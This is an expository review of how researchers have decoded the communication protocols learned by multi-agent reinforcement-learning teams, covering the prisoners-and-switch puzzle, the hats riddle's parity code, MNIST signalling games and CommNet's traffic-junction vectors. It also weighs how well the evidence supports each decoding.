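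From the end of day 2, On means that two different prisoners have visited and Off means that only one has. The proof is by induction. The day 2 visitor sets the switch to Off if they also visited on day 1 and to On if they did not, so the code is correct at the end of day 2. Suppose it is correct at the end of day 2 or any later day and the game is still going. If the next visitor has been before, the number of different visitors stays the same and so does the switch. If the next visitor is new and finds the switch Off, the number rises from one to two and the visitor turns the switch On. If the next visitor is new and finds it On, two others have already visited, so this is the third prisoner and "Tell" is correct.

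A team that follows the tree never announces too early that all three prisoners have visited the room, and it always makes the announcement on the day the last of them first visits. It therefore succeeds in all 540 sequences where success is possible and earns the maximum average reward of 0.741.

The count fits into one bit because the game ends when it reaches three. After day 1, a newcomer (a prisoner who has not been in the room before) can only arrive after one or two others, and the switch has two positions. The prisoners also have information that doesn't come through the switch. They all know the date, so they know that exactly one prisoner has been in the room before day 2, and each remembers its own visits. Foerster and colleagues point out that the agents have to learn to keep track of both the date and their visits.

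All prisoners also follow the same instructions under the tree, unlike in the counter strategy. The networks could have assigned roles, since each agent receives its own index number as an input, but this wasn't necessary. van Ditmarsch, Hartley and colleagues (2017) describe another shared rule, which Michael Hartley devised for prisoners who do not know the date. Each prisoner starts with one token. Those who still have tokens drop one by turning the light on and pick one up by turning it off, until somebody holds them all. By their equations, three prisoners who start with the light off need 10 days on average. (The paper prints 24, but that is the formula's value when the light is already on and all three still hold their tokens, which makes one token too many.) Without the six-day limit, the learned tree would take 5.5 days on average, which is the average time until all three have visited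 and therefore the minimum for any strategy that waits for certainty.

### Which parts of the code are arbitrary

The switch setting on day 1 conveys no information. The day-2 visitor already knows that there has been one visit and ignores the switch, so the first visitor could just as well turn it off. The tree therefore works even if nobody knows the switch's initial setting. Someone who watched the switch without noting the date would be misled, because On corresponds to one visitor after day 1 and two visitors after every later day.

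On and Off could also swap meanings from day 2 onwards, or only on some days, as long as senders and receivers both made the change. Only the switch's settings at the end of days 2 to 5 matter, and the meanings can be swapped or kept for each of those four days, so 16 versions of this code score equally well. In most of them, a returning prisoner would sometimes have to flip the switch just to keep its meaning the same.

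Human puzzle solvers have found part of the same code, the first three rows of the table. *100 prisoners and a lightbulb* (Majerech, 2022) describes strategies for larger groups that open with a "snowball" phase, in which On means that every visitor so far has been new. The first visitor turns the light on only for consistency. If the same prisoner returns on day 2, they turn it off, and the next visitor knows that only one prisoner has visited before.

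### How well the evidence supports the tree

The evidence that the tree describes the networks comes from the 1,000 episodes and the score, because a perfect strategy is not necessarily the one the networks use.

If the warden chose at random, 1,000 episodes would include about 75% of the 729 possible sequences, since each has a $(728/729)^{1000} \approx 0.25$ chance of never coming up. So the sample probably missed some, and an exception that affected one rare sequence could have escaped notice. A wrong branch would very likely have shown up, because the tree has only six branches and each is used in about a third of episodes or more.

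The score adds something that the sample cannot. Consider a newcomer on day 6. It has seen nothing so far except its cell, so it has only the switch to go on. To earn the oracle score, it must tell if two others have been in the room and keep quiet if only one has. The bit left on day 5 therefore has to separate one visitor from two in any team with a perfect score, and the only freedom is which way round. (Foerster and colleagues measured the score from a limited number of episodes, so an error in one sequence out of 729 would not have shown up.)

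The score alone does not determine which strategy the agents used on earlier days. DIAL's agents lost nothing by waiting, because a true announcement earned +1 on any day. Suppose they had kept quiet until day 6 and used the switch to record whether the number of different visitors so far was odd or even. On day 6, a newcomer who found "even" would know that two others had visited, and would announce. A returning prisoner who had missed at least one day would know that someone else had visited, so "odd" would have to mean three. This team would also succeed in all 540 sequences. The sampled episodes rule this code out, because agents in the tree announce from day 3 onwards. For DDRQN, the training set-up also counts against it, because a discount factor of 0.95 made late announcements worth less.

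Ordinary play cannot show whether a returning visitor copies the switch or writes the count from memory. According to the tree, it leaves the switch alone, which in DIAL means that it repeats the bit it received. But it could also work out the correct count without that bit. If it has been in the room every day, it is the only visitor so far. If it has missed a day, somebody else has visited, and since nobody has told yet, the count must be two. Both strategies would send exactly the same bits in every normal episode.

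Changing the switch between visits would distinguish the two. Suppose the visitors are A, B, A and C, in that order, and an experimenter flips the switch from On to Off after B leaves. If A copies what it finds, the switch stays Off. C then concludes that only one other prisoner has visited and turns the light on instead of telling. No newcomers remain, so the team ends with 0. If A writes from memory, it turns the light back on and C tells correctly. Foerster and colleagues describe no such test, so their tree is untested as an account of what the agents do when a message is wrong. It does fully decode how the team plays under the normal rules, and it comes with a proof that the stated strategy earns the full reward.

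### Why four prisoners do not fit

With four prisoners, a newcomer may arrive after one, two or three others, and the switch still has only two positions.

A prisoner who first visits on day 9 must respond differently depending on whether one, two or three others have already visited. If three have, it should announce that everyone has been there. If two have, it should leave the switch in a setting that means "three so far", so that the last prisoner can make the announcement on day 10. If only one has, it must leave the other setting, or a newcomer on day 10 would make a false announcement. The day 9 newcomer has received only one bit, so it can't respond correctly in all three cases. Waiting until day 10 to announce does not help, because a prisoner who came on day 1 and returned on day 10 would find the same setting whether everyone had visited or somebody was still missing. No team with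 a one-bit switch can therefore match the oracle here.

Work on the original puzzle supports the same conclusion. Majerech lists the best average times for prisoners who must be certain that everyone has visited and have no time limit. For three prisoners the figure is 5.5 days, exactly the average time it takes everyone to visit. For four it is 12.3 days, although everyone has visited after 8.3 days on average. The four prisoners need the extra four days to become certain because the channel is too small.

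DDRQN's agents had only ten days and learned a strategy that did not guarantee success. In most of ten runs they clearly beat the "tell on last day" baseline and approached 90% of the oracle score, but in some they did not do significantly better than that baseline. Foerster and colleagues found that the agents typically used On to signal that two prisoners had visited and Off to signal three. The fourth prisoner to arrive always told, but in about 5% of cases an agent told too early.

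A code with no setting for "one visitor" should lead to this kind of mistake, and a hand-made extension of the three-prisoner tree shows how often. On days 1 and 2, the prisoners do as before. The visitor on day 3 can still use the date, the switch and its own memory to work out exactly how many different prisoners have visited, and sets the switch to "three" if three have and to "two" otherwise. From day 4, returning prisoners leave the switch alone. A newcomer changes the switch to "three" if it is at "two", and tells if it is already at "three".

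This goes wrong only if the same prisoner makes all of the first three visits, which happens 1 time in 16. The switch then reads "two" when the true number is one, and the count stays one too high until somebody tells falsely. That prisoner can sometimes correct the count. If it returns and finds "three", it knows that only one newcomer has visited since, because a second would have told, so it can set the switch back to "two".

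| Strategy for four prisoners and ten days | Average reward | Share of oracle score | False announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.781 | 100% | None |
| Counter | 0.070 | 9% | None |
| Tell on last day | 0.561 | 72% | 21.9% |
| Extended tree | 0.681 | 87% | 6.1% |
| Extended tree with repair | 0.710 | 91% | 4.2% |
| DDRQN, most runs | | Approaching 90% | About 5% |

DDRQN's results fall between the two versions of the extended tree. This makes it plausible that the agents had found something similar, but it doesn't decode their protocol, because other rules could produce the same percentages and "typically" doesn't specify what the agents did in the remaining cases. The three-prisoner protocol has a rule for every history in normal play, while the four-prisoner protocol has only a well-supported label for each switch setting and a known error rate.

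It is tempting to blame the number of possible strategies, which is enormous. On each day an agent observes one of three things: that it is in its cell, that it is in the room with the light on, or that it is in the room with the light off. After $t$ days it can have $3^t$ histories. Foerster and colleagues allow four options for each, two actions times two messages, so that over $T$ days one agent has

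$$4^{3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^T} = 4^{(3^{T+1} - 3)/2}$$

possible policies. For $T = 10$ this is $4^{88572}$, and for four agents together it is $4^{354288}$, a number with more than 213,000 digits. (An earlier version of the DIAL paper gives $4^{88572}$ as the total for four prisoners, but that counts only one agent.) The figure is generous, since it allows four options even to an agent that is sitting in its cell.

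But the same formula gives $4^{3276}$ joint policies for three prisoners, also far too many to search one by one, and six lines of a table were enough to describe the one the agents learned. That protocol was so short because a newcomer had only two possibilities to tell apart, and the switch had a position for each.

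## Parity and digit codes in the hats riddle and the MNIST games

Foerster and colleagues tried DDRQN on a second prison puzzle, the hats riddle. Its best possible code is known, so it is easy to check whether the agents found it.

An executioner lines up the prisoners in single file and puts a red or blue hat on each. Prisoners can see the hats in front of them, but not their own or those behind. Starting at the back of the line, each prisoner names a colour and survives if it matches their hat. Everyone hears the answers, but nobody learns which were right. The prisoners can agree on a plan the night before.

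In the learning task, agent 1 stands at the back and agent $n$ at the front. Agent $m$ receives the $m-1$ answers before its own and the colours of the $n-m$ hats ahead of it, and the team's reward is the number of correct answers. The agents have no separate channel, so each answer has to serve as both a guess and a message. Agent 1 observes nothing that bears on its own hat, so it will be right half the time whatever it says and can use its answer purely as a message.

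### The parity strategy

Agent 1 counts the blue hats it can see and announces their parity, saying "blue" if the number is even and "red" if it is odd. Each later agent adds the blue hats it sees to the "blue" answers it has heard from agents after agent 1. If the total has the announced parity, the agent's own hat must be red, and otherwise it must be blue.

Suppose five agents wear, from back to front, blue, blue, red, blue and blue.

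| Agent | Own hat | Blue hats it sees | "Blue" answers since the first | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 3 | | 3 (odd) | "Red", which announces odd |
| 2 | Blue | 2 | 0 | 2 (even) | "Blue" |
| 3 | Red | 2 | 1 | 3 (odd) | "Red" |
| 4 | Blue | 1 | 1 | 2 (even) | "Blue" |
| 5 | Blue | 0 | 2 | 2 (even) | "Blue" |

Agent 1 happens to be wrong here, and the other four are right. Over many line-ups, the team averages $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$ correct answers, or 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 from guessing. *Too Many Hats* (2018) gives the same result, that every prisoner after the first can be certain, before going on to harder versions of the puzzle.

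Only parity and its mirror image, with "red" and "blue" swapped, can reach the perfect average of $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which requires agents 2 to $n$ always to be right. If two line-ups differ only in agent 3's hat, agent 3 sees the same hats ahead in both and hears the same correct answer from agent 2, so it can distinguish them only by the first answer. The first answer must therefore change whenever agent 3's hat changes and, by the same argument, whenever any other hat in front of agent 1 changes. Only the two parity codes have this property, so a perfect score alone would identify the code as one of them.

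### How often the agents used it

Foerster and colleagues trained one shared network that reads the answers with one recurrent module and the hats with another. They started with small teams and allowed larger ones whenever performance came close to the optimum. They set the exploration rate to $1 - 0.5^{1/n}$, so half of all training episodes had no random answers. With ten agents, the shared network scored close to the optimum and much higher than separate networks or a table of reward estimates.

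They then measured how often agent 1's answer matched the parity of the hats it saw. A coin would match half the time.

| Number of agents | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with parity | 100% | 100% | 79.6% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

The paper's text calls the encoding "almost perfect" for three, five and eight agents, which is hard to reconcile with 79.6% agreement for eight agents. The score may still have been almost perfect. If agent 1 announces the wrong parity and the others follow the parity rule, agent 2 gets its own hat wrong, but that wrong answer cancels the error for everyone after it. (In the five-agent example, a false "blue" from agent 1 makes agent 2 say "red", and agents 3, 4 and 5 are still right.) So 79.6% agreement could lower the score by as little as about 0.2 correct answers from the optimal 7.5.

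With 12 or more agents, the first answer matched parity only about half the time, yet the team's score stayed close to optimal. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a different solution, distributed over the team. They believe, but do not show, that more of the agents were passing on information about other hats through their answers. They give no rule for this solution, and it remains unknown.

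Several codes would fit the published facts. The scores below come from working out each code by hand for 12 agents.

| Code for 12 agents | First answer matches parity | Average correct answers | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 6 | 52% |
| Agents 1, 3, 5 and so on name the colour of the next hat | 50% | 9 | 78% |
| Two groups of six each use parity separately | 50% | 11 | 96% |
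| Agent 1 always says "blue" and agent 2 announces the parity of the hats ahead | 50% | 11 | 96% |
| All 12 use parity | 100% | 11.5 | 100% |

Neither the score nor the agreement figure distinguishes the two codes that average 11. One is the parity strategy started one place late, which would not show up in the agreement figure because that figure covers only the first answer. The evidence therefore shows that agent 1 wasn't announcing parity, but it doesn't quite establish that the larger teams had given parity up.

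Changing one hat at a time in an agent's input and recording whether its answer changes could show which protocol the team uses. With two groups of six, agent 1's answer would depend only on the five hats nearest to it. With parity started late, agent 1's answer would depend on none of the hats, and agent 2's would depend on every hat it sees. The experiment would also take little compute. With 12 agents, each has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible inputs, so a table of the whole team's behavior would have 24,576 rows.

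Parity is a simple rule, but it is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, which may explain why agents drop it. Knowing ten of eleven hats gives no information about the parity of all eleven, so a network that has learned part of the pattern scores no higher than one that has learned none. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that for networks with one hidden layer, a standard form of gradient training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the parity. These networks can represent parity with only one more unit than there are inputs, but for nearly all starting weights the gradient is too small to guide training.

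The theorem does not directly cover the hats riddle. Its guarantee holds only for parities over many more than 19 inputs. Foerster and colleagues also started with short lines and used recurrent networks, which could in principle keep one running bit and flip it at every blue hat. Still, the theorem makes a code built from several short parities a plausible guess, since each short parity would be easier to learn than the full one.

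### A digit's parity or its colour

Foerster and colleagues built two further games for DIAL from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a random digit in red or green. Each sends the other one bit, and then each chooses an action $u$, which is 0 or 1. Write $c$ for the agent's own colour (0 or 1) and $d$ for its own digit, and $c'$ and $d'$ for its partner's. The agent's reward is

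$$r = 2(-1)^{u + c + d'} + (-1)^{u + d + c'}$$

and the team receives the sum of the two agents' rewards. Since $-1$ to an even power is $+1$ and to an odd power is $-1$, only the parity of a digit matters.

An agent needs the parity of its partner's digit to control the first term and its partner's colour to control the second, but one bit cannot carry both. If the partners send parity, each can always choose $u$ so that the first term is $+2$. The second term is then $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, so on average each agent earns 2 and the team earns 4. If they send colour, each agent can secure the $+1$ but the first term averages zero, so the team earns 2. Without messages, the team earns 0 on average.

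A second bit would not raise the average reward. An oracle agent that knew both facts would still have only one action, which sets the signs of both terms together. If the terms agree, the reward is 3, and if they conflict, the best reward is 1. The average is 2 per agent, the same as with one well-chosen bit.

RIAL did not settle on that bit. Its score fluctuated around what Foerster and colleagues call local minima in the space of protocols, meaning codes that small changes do not improve. They do not identify these codes, but sending colour is an obvious candidate. If the team has settled on colour and one sender switches to parity while its partner still reads the bit as colour, the partner's action no longer controls either term of the reward, and the average reward from that action drops from 1 to 0. The same happens if the receiver switches first. Raising the team's average reward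 from 2 to 4 requires agents to change how they send and read the bit at the same time, which rarely happens through trial and error.

DIAL with shared parameters reached the optimal protocol, and its code can be inferred from its score, as in the hats riddle. The first term of the reward always outweighs the second, so the best action always depends on the parity of the partner's digit, and any bit that leaves that parity in doubt loses reward. A sender could map the ten digits to zeros and ones in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, but only two earn the full reward of 4, sending 1 for odd digits and 0 for even digits, or the reverse.

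### Ten digits in four bits

The other game, multi-step MNIST, is the digit game Foerster and colleagues used to test channel noise. Each agent must name its partner's digit, and the team earns 0.5 for each correct guess. In the full five-step game, each agent receives four usable bits, the fewest that can distinguish ten digits. DIAL's agents played this game optimally.

To read the code, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes and recorded which bit agent 1 sent at each of the four steps for each digit it held. That gives about 100 episodes for each of the ten digits, which is a large sample for a ten-by-four grid.

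The grid describes only the sender, but most of the receiver's behavior can be inferred from the score. The receiver has no information about its partner's digit except the four bits, so a team that guesses correctly must give every digit its own four-bit word, and the receiver must map each word back to the same digit. A person could replace the sender by looking at the image and sending the word listed for that digit, or replace the receiver by looking up the word that arrives.

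The grid does not predict what a sender does with a 4 that looks like a 9, because the agents see pixels rather than digits. It also does not show how the receiver would respond to six of the sixteen four-bit words, because those words never occur in normal play.

Reading a code from the receiver's side fills the second gap. *EGG* (2019), which presents a toolkit for building communication games, uses this approach on a different MNIST game, in which the receiver has to redraw the sender's image from two symbols. It feeds the receiver all 100 possible two-symbol messages and shows the resulting images. The first symbol tended to set which digit appeared. Depending on the first symbol, the second either had no effect or changed the digit's style. For instance, when the first symbol was 7, the second controlled the slant of a handwritten 1. The same test on the multi-step game would need only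 16 trials.

Unlike in the other two tasks, nobody could have predicted this code from the reward. The digit 0 can have any of the 16 words, 1 can have any of the remaining 15, and so on down to 7 choices for the digit 9:

$$16 \times 15 \times \dots \times 7 = \frac{16!}{6!} = 29{,}059{,}430{,}400$$

All 29 billion codes yield the same reward. Reordering the four bits or swapping 0 and 1 in any of them produces only a trivial variant, so each code has $4! \times 2^4 = 384$ versions. That leaves about 76 million codes that differ in substance.

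### When a table is all there is

One of those 76 million is ordinary binary notation, in which 5 is 0101. If a team used it, or any of its 384 versions, its protocol could be described in one sentence. Most of the others have no such description and can only be specified by listing the ten words.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the difference precise. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so more regular objects have shorter programs (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong et al., 2024, *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*). In this sense, a protocol follows a rule if some description of it is much shorter than the full list of cases. With 20 agents, the first agent could face any of $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ line-ups, but the parity rule can be stated in the same sentence as for three agents.

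Digit codes leave little room for a gap. Specifying one of 29 billion codes takes about 35 bits. There are fewer than $2^{25}$, or 34 million, descriptions shorter than 25 bits, so at most about one code in 870 can have a description that short. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) uses the same kind of counting argument to show that most one-to-one codes have no short description.

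Codes with reusable parts are a small minority for the same reason. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) gives a small example with four objects (a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle) and four two-letter messages. Of the 256 possible codes, 24 give every object its own message. Eight of these are compositional, meaning that one letter stands for colour and the other for shape, and the remaining 16 have to be learned object by object. With two attributes of four values each, about 21 trillion codes give every object its own message, and only 1,152 of them are compositional. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) suggests this imbalance as one reason why its agents' messages had no clear structure.

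Training favors some codes over others, though. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks generally learn compositional codes faster than others, which should make rule-based codes more likely. Parity shows why this isn't a safe assumption, because gradient training struggles with it even though its rule is very short. In multi-step MNIST, the reward doesn't favor a numerical code, since guessing 4 for a 5 is as wrong as guessing 9. Any pattern in the learned code is more likely to come from the images, because similar words might be easier to learn for digits that look alike.

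A code can also follow a consistent rule and still be hard for outsiders to guess. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models play a game in which one gives a hint card to tell the other which card to pick. One model used a consistent convention and could write it out, but the convention was essentially arbitrary, and another agent would be unlikely to arrive at it independently. Parity has a small arbitrary part as well, since "blue" could just as well mean odd.

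The difference matters in practice when a decoder meets cases they have not seen. De Ponte et al. (2026) point out in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* that one part of an arbitrary code probably gives no information about the rest. Someone who knows the words for nine digits can say only that the word for the tenth is one of the seven left over, while someone who has worked out parity from lines of five hats can say what agent 1 should answer in a line of fifty.

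The rule extends to more colours. With eight colours numbered 0 to 7, the first agent announces the sum of the hats it sees, modulo 8 (the remainder after division by 8). Each later agent finds its own colour by subtracting the hats it sees and the answers since the first from this total, modulo 8. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, program this scheme into their agents so that one public signal gives every teammate a different private message. Because the scheme is programmed rather than learned, that part of the agents' protocol needs no decoding.

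## What CommNet's communication vectors were found to carry

CommNet's agents send vectors of real numbers, and two of these are almost never identical. Anyone decoding them cannot practically list the possible messages, as they could with a bit or a four-bit word, so they have to group similar vectors and then find out what the members of each group have in common. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet and tried this for a team of simulated cars.

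### How the vectors travel

At each time step, an encoder turns agent $j$'s observation into a hidden vector $h_j^0$. The agents then go through $K$ rounds of the same two operations:

$$h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i), \qquad c_j^{i+1} = \frac{\sum_{s \neq j} h_s^{i+1}}{J-1}$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents, $f^i$ is a small neural network that all agents share, and $c_j$ is the average of the hidden vectors $h_s$ of all the other agents $s$. After the last round, a final layer turns $h_j^K$ into a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. In these equations, $c_j^0$ is zero, so a team with $K = 2$ exchanges vectors only once before it acts. In the recurrent versions, each time step is one round, and the hidden vector carries over to the next step.

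Because $c_j$ is an average, the same network works for any number of agents in any order, and cars can enter and leave. Gradients pass from receiver to sender during training, as in DIAL. But CommNet's agents still send real numbers after training, so nothing pushes their signals into two separate clusters.

In the simplest version, $f$ is a single layer, $h_j^{i+1} = \sigma(H h_j^i + C c_j^i)$, where $H$ and $C$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Because $c_j^i$ is the average of the other agents' hidden vectors, each sender $s$ adds $C h_s/(J-1)$ to a receiver's input to $\sigma$. The sender broadcasts all of $h_s$, but it affects receivers only through $C h_s$, so $C h_s$ is the natural thing to record.

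### The traffic junction

The cars drive on a $14 \times 14$ grid where two two-way roads cross. At every step, a new car may enter from each of the four directions, up to 10 cars, and the program assigns it one of three routes. A car can only "gas" (advance one cell) or "brake" (stay put). It sees other cars within the $3 \times 3$ block around it and can communicate with every car on the grid.

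Two cars collide if they occupy the same cell. The team loses 10 points for each collision, but the collision doesn't stop either car. To discourage the team from just parking its cars, the task also deducts $0.01\tau$ points per step for each car, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since that car arrived. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each kind of team five times. The table gives average failure rates (in percent) for three kinds of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory.

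| Team | Feed-forward | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| One fully connected network for all cars | 12.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| CommNet | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

With an LSTM, communication cuts the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. Cars that cannot communicate still succeed in over 90% of episodes because they can see their neighbours. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) calls communication "trivial" in this task once cars can see one cell ahead, since that gives them time to brake.

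Blind cars depend on messages much more. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) removed the cars' vision on a $14 \times 14$ grid. Teams without communication then succeeded in 3.4% of episodes, and CommNet teams in 54.3%, so CommNet's vectors must carry something useful about the other cars. The 2016 paper gives about 90% for blind CommNet cars, so the success rate depends a good deal on how they are trained.

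### From vectors to clusters

To find out what the communication vectors carried, Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's hidden vector $h$ and its communication vector $C h$ over many runs. They don't say which of the three networks the vectors came from, but in all three the hidden vector has 50 numbers, too many to plot directly.

They therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the first two coordinates gives the two-dimensional plot that preserves the most spread. Vectors that differ only in the other 48 directions appear at the same point, and the paper doesn't report how much of the spread the plot leaves out.

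The hidden vectors were scattered widely, while the communication vectors were much more clustered. The matrix $C$ mapped most hidden vectors close to zero, including many that were not close to zero themselves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues infer that a car usually stays silent unless it has something the others need. They suggest that the reason may be the shared channel, since the cars could not understand any message if they all communicated at once.

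A few distinct clusters lay away from zero. To interpret them, the researchers ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded both cars' positions and communication vectors whenever one braked. They describe three clusters: A and B, whose vectors each came consistently from a car in one particular cell, and C, whose vectors came from a car in either of two cells. In each case, the other car tended to be braking at particular places where a collision threatened. So a vector from cluster A seems to mean roughly "there is a car in this cell", and the receiver seems to respond by giving way.

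In the full task, a map of the average length of the communication vectors sent from each cell shows that one cell on each of the four roads into the junction sends longer vectors. A map of where cars brake shows that cars coming from the left never yield to traffic from other directions.

That last pattern looks like a right-of-way rule. The reward doesn't favour the left, and the junction looks the same after a quarter turn, so giving priority to any other road would have earned the same reward. The choice of the left is therefore a convention of this particular team. Such a rule also simplifies the protocol, because a car that never yields doesn't need to know about cross traffic.

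The strong signals on the approach roads fit a later result. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* added a network that uses a car's own observation to determine whether the car should request messages. A map of these requests shows that blind cars made them often before and inside the junction and less often after it, where a car can safely drive on.

### How much the clusters prove

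The cluster labels have good circumstantial support, but no one tested them by changing a vector and watching how the other car responded. An obvious test would be to keep both cars in the same positions, replace a vector from cluster A with one of the near-zero vectors, and check whether the other car still brakes. It might, since a car that can see its neighbours may have another reason to stop.

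Another problem is that the researchers recorded the two-car runs only when a car braked, so the data cannot show how often a car sent a cluster A vector and the other car did not brake. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) used a fuller version of the method on agents with discrete messages, pairing a PCA plot of nine messages with a heat map of where an agent sent a given message, regardless of what happened next.

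Two cars are also a long way from ten. At the end of training, a car enters from each direction with probability 0.2 per step, or 0.8 cars per step in total. A trip covers about 14 cells, so about 11 cars would be on the road if the limit allowed it, and the grid is usually close to full. With two cars, the receiver gets its partner's vector at full strength. With ten, it gets one ninth of that vector plus one ninth of each of eight others. A car that brakes for a cluster A vector won't necessarily brake for a ninth of one. (Two-car traffic is at least familiar to the network, because training began with an arrival probability of 0.05, which puts about three cars on the road.)

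Averaging also hides who sent what. Knowing what each vector means on its own isn't enough to decode an average, because different sets of messages can produce the same average, depending on the code. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) examined this in a smaller game in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*. Three agents each receive one of eight labels, and each has to say how many of the others have the same label. Each agent sends four numbers and receives the average of the other two agents' messages. The trained agents used only two of the four numbers, so each label's message can be plotted as a point on a plane. The eight points lay roughly along a curve.

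The averages are readable because the points lie on a curve. On a curve that always bends the same way, no two pairs have the same midpoint. If the points were evenly spaced along a straight line, the first and third labels would have the same average as the second label twice. In the learned code, a receiver can tell apart the averages of 34 of the 36 possible pairs, but the averages of the other two nearly coincide because they involve three points on an almost straight stretch. Label 0 sits at (2.03, 1.91), nearly halfway between label 6 at (1.93, 3.72) and label 7 at (2.16, 0), so "0 and 0" is hard to distinguish from "6 and 7". In every other case, a receiver can recover which labels the others have. It can't tell which agent has which label, but the game doesn't require that.

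### The lever game

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on another task that a count is enough to solve. The program draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull one of five levers, seeing only its own ID number. The score is the number of different levers pulled, divided by five.

CommNet scored 0.94 with reinforcement learning and 0.99 with supervised training, in which the researchers gave each agent the correct lever as a target. Agents without communication scored 0.59 either way, which is a weak baseline because random choice does better. If five agents pick levers uniformly at random, each lever goes unpulled with probability $(4/5)^5 = 0.328$, so the expected score is 0.672. The gain from communication should therefore be measured from about 0.67, and it is still large.

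For the supervised version, the targets came from sorting the five agents' IDs. The agent with the lowest ID was to pull the first lever, the next lowest the second, and so on. An agent can find its rank from the average of the others' messages without knowing who sent what. Suppose each agent sends a row of zeros and ones, where position $k$ is 1 if its ID is above $k$. If the IDs are 12, 87, 205, 310 and 466, agent 205 looks at position 205 of the average and finds 0.5. Two of the other four agents therefore have higher IDs, so it pulls the third lever. This code is invented for illustration, and it would need more positions than the 128 numbers in CommNet's vectors.

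The paper's evidence about the learned code is a PCA plot of the supervised agents' hidden states, coloured by ID. The colours change smoothly across the plot, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues take to suggest that agents communicate their IDs. This is poor evidence, because an agent's hidden state would reflect its own ID even without communication. The training targets also favoured arranging IDs in order, since low IDs usually go with the first levers. The score of 0.99 is better evidence, because an agent cannot know its rank without receiving some information about the other IDs.

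The plot and the sorting rule do not explain how the team trained by reinforcement learning reached 0.94, and its method has not been decoded. The reward did not depend on order, so any rule that sent the five agents to five different levers would have worked.

### Silence as a signal

The near-zero vectors in the traffic junction are worth decoding along with the clusters, because a car's silence also rules out some possibilities. In an invented example, car 1 is about to enter the junction, and car 2 is equally likely to be in any of four cells. The cars will collide if car 1 drives on while car 2 is in one of them, cell X. Car 2 sends a long vector from cell X and a zero vector from the other three, so car 1 can infer from a zero vector that car 2 is not in cell X.

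| What car 1 receives | Chance that car 2 is in cell X | Average cost of driving on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel at all | 25% | 2.5 | Brake |
| Long vector | 100% | 10 | Brake |
| Zero vector | 0% | 0 | Gas |

Waiting one step adds only about 0.15 to the penalty for a 14-cell trip, so without a communication channel car 1 should brake. The long vector therefore leaves its action unchanged, while the zero vector lets it drive. A decoder who treated the zero vector as the absence of a message would miss the only message that changes what car 1 does.

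The usual test for empty messages also cannot detect whether silence carries meaning. In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) call a message "null" if removing it leaves the reward practically unchanged. They tested blind cars trained with IC3Net, a successor to CommNet, and found that 53% of the messages the cars sent on an easy junction and 54% on a hard one were null. But deleting a message replaces it with a zero vector, so deleting a zero vector changes nothing and the test always classifies silence as meaningless. Detecting the effect of silence requires replacing it with a vector from one of the clusters, which in the example would make car 1 brake for no reason.

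Deletion can also mislead when messages overlap. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, point out that if two messages carry the same information, removing either one has almost no effect on performance, so both seem unnecessary. In a related result, Karten and colleagues found that after they removed some null messages, they could remove others too. The general finding that cars at the junction need few messages does hold up. Zuo and colleagues first trained cars with no limit on messages, then trained them to drop those of low value. The cars kept about 5% of their messages, and their success rates were comparable to those of teams that sent everything.

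The meaning of silence also depends on what the receiver's network gets when no message arrives. In *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020), receivers keep the last message they got, so silence amounts to "no change". When the researchers replaced missing messages with zeros instead, the agents tended towards sending all the time.

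### A gate that learns when to speak

In CommNet, silence is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how short a vector counts as silent. IC3Net, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes it explicit. Each agent $j$ has a gate $g_j$ that is either 0 or 1, and the average becomes

$$c_j^{t+1} = C\, \frac{\sum_{s \neq j} g_s^{t+1}\, h_s^{t+1}}{J-1}$$

A small network computes the gate from the agent's hidden vector. The agents learn the gate by trial and error, as they learn their other actions. Each agent trains on its own reward instead of the team's, so the design also works for agents that compete.

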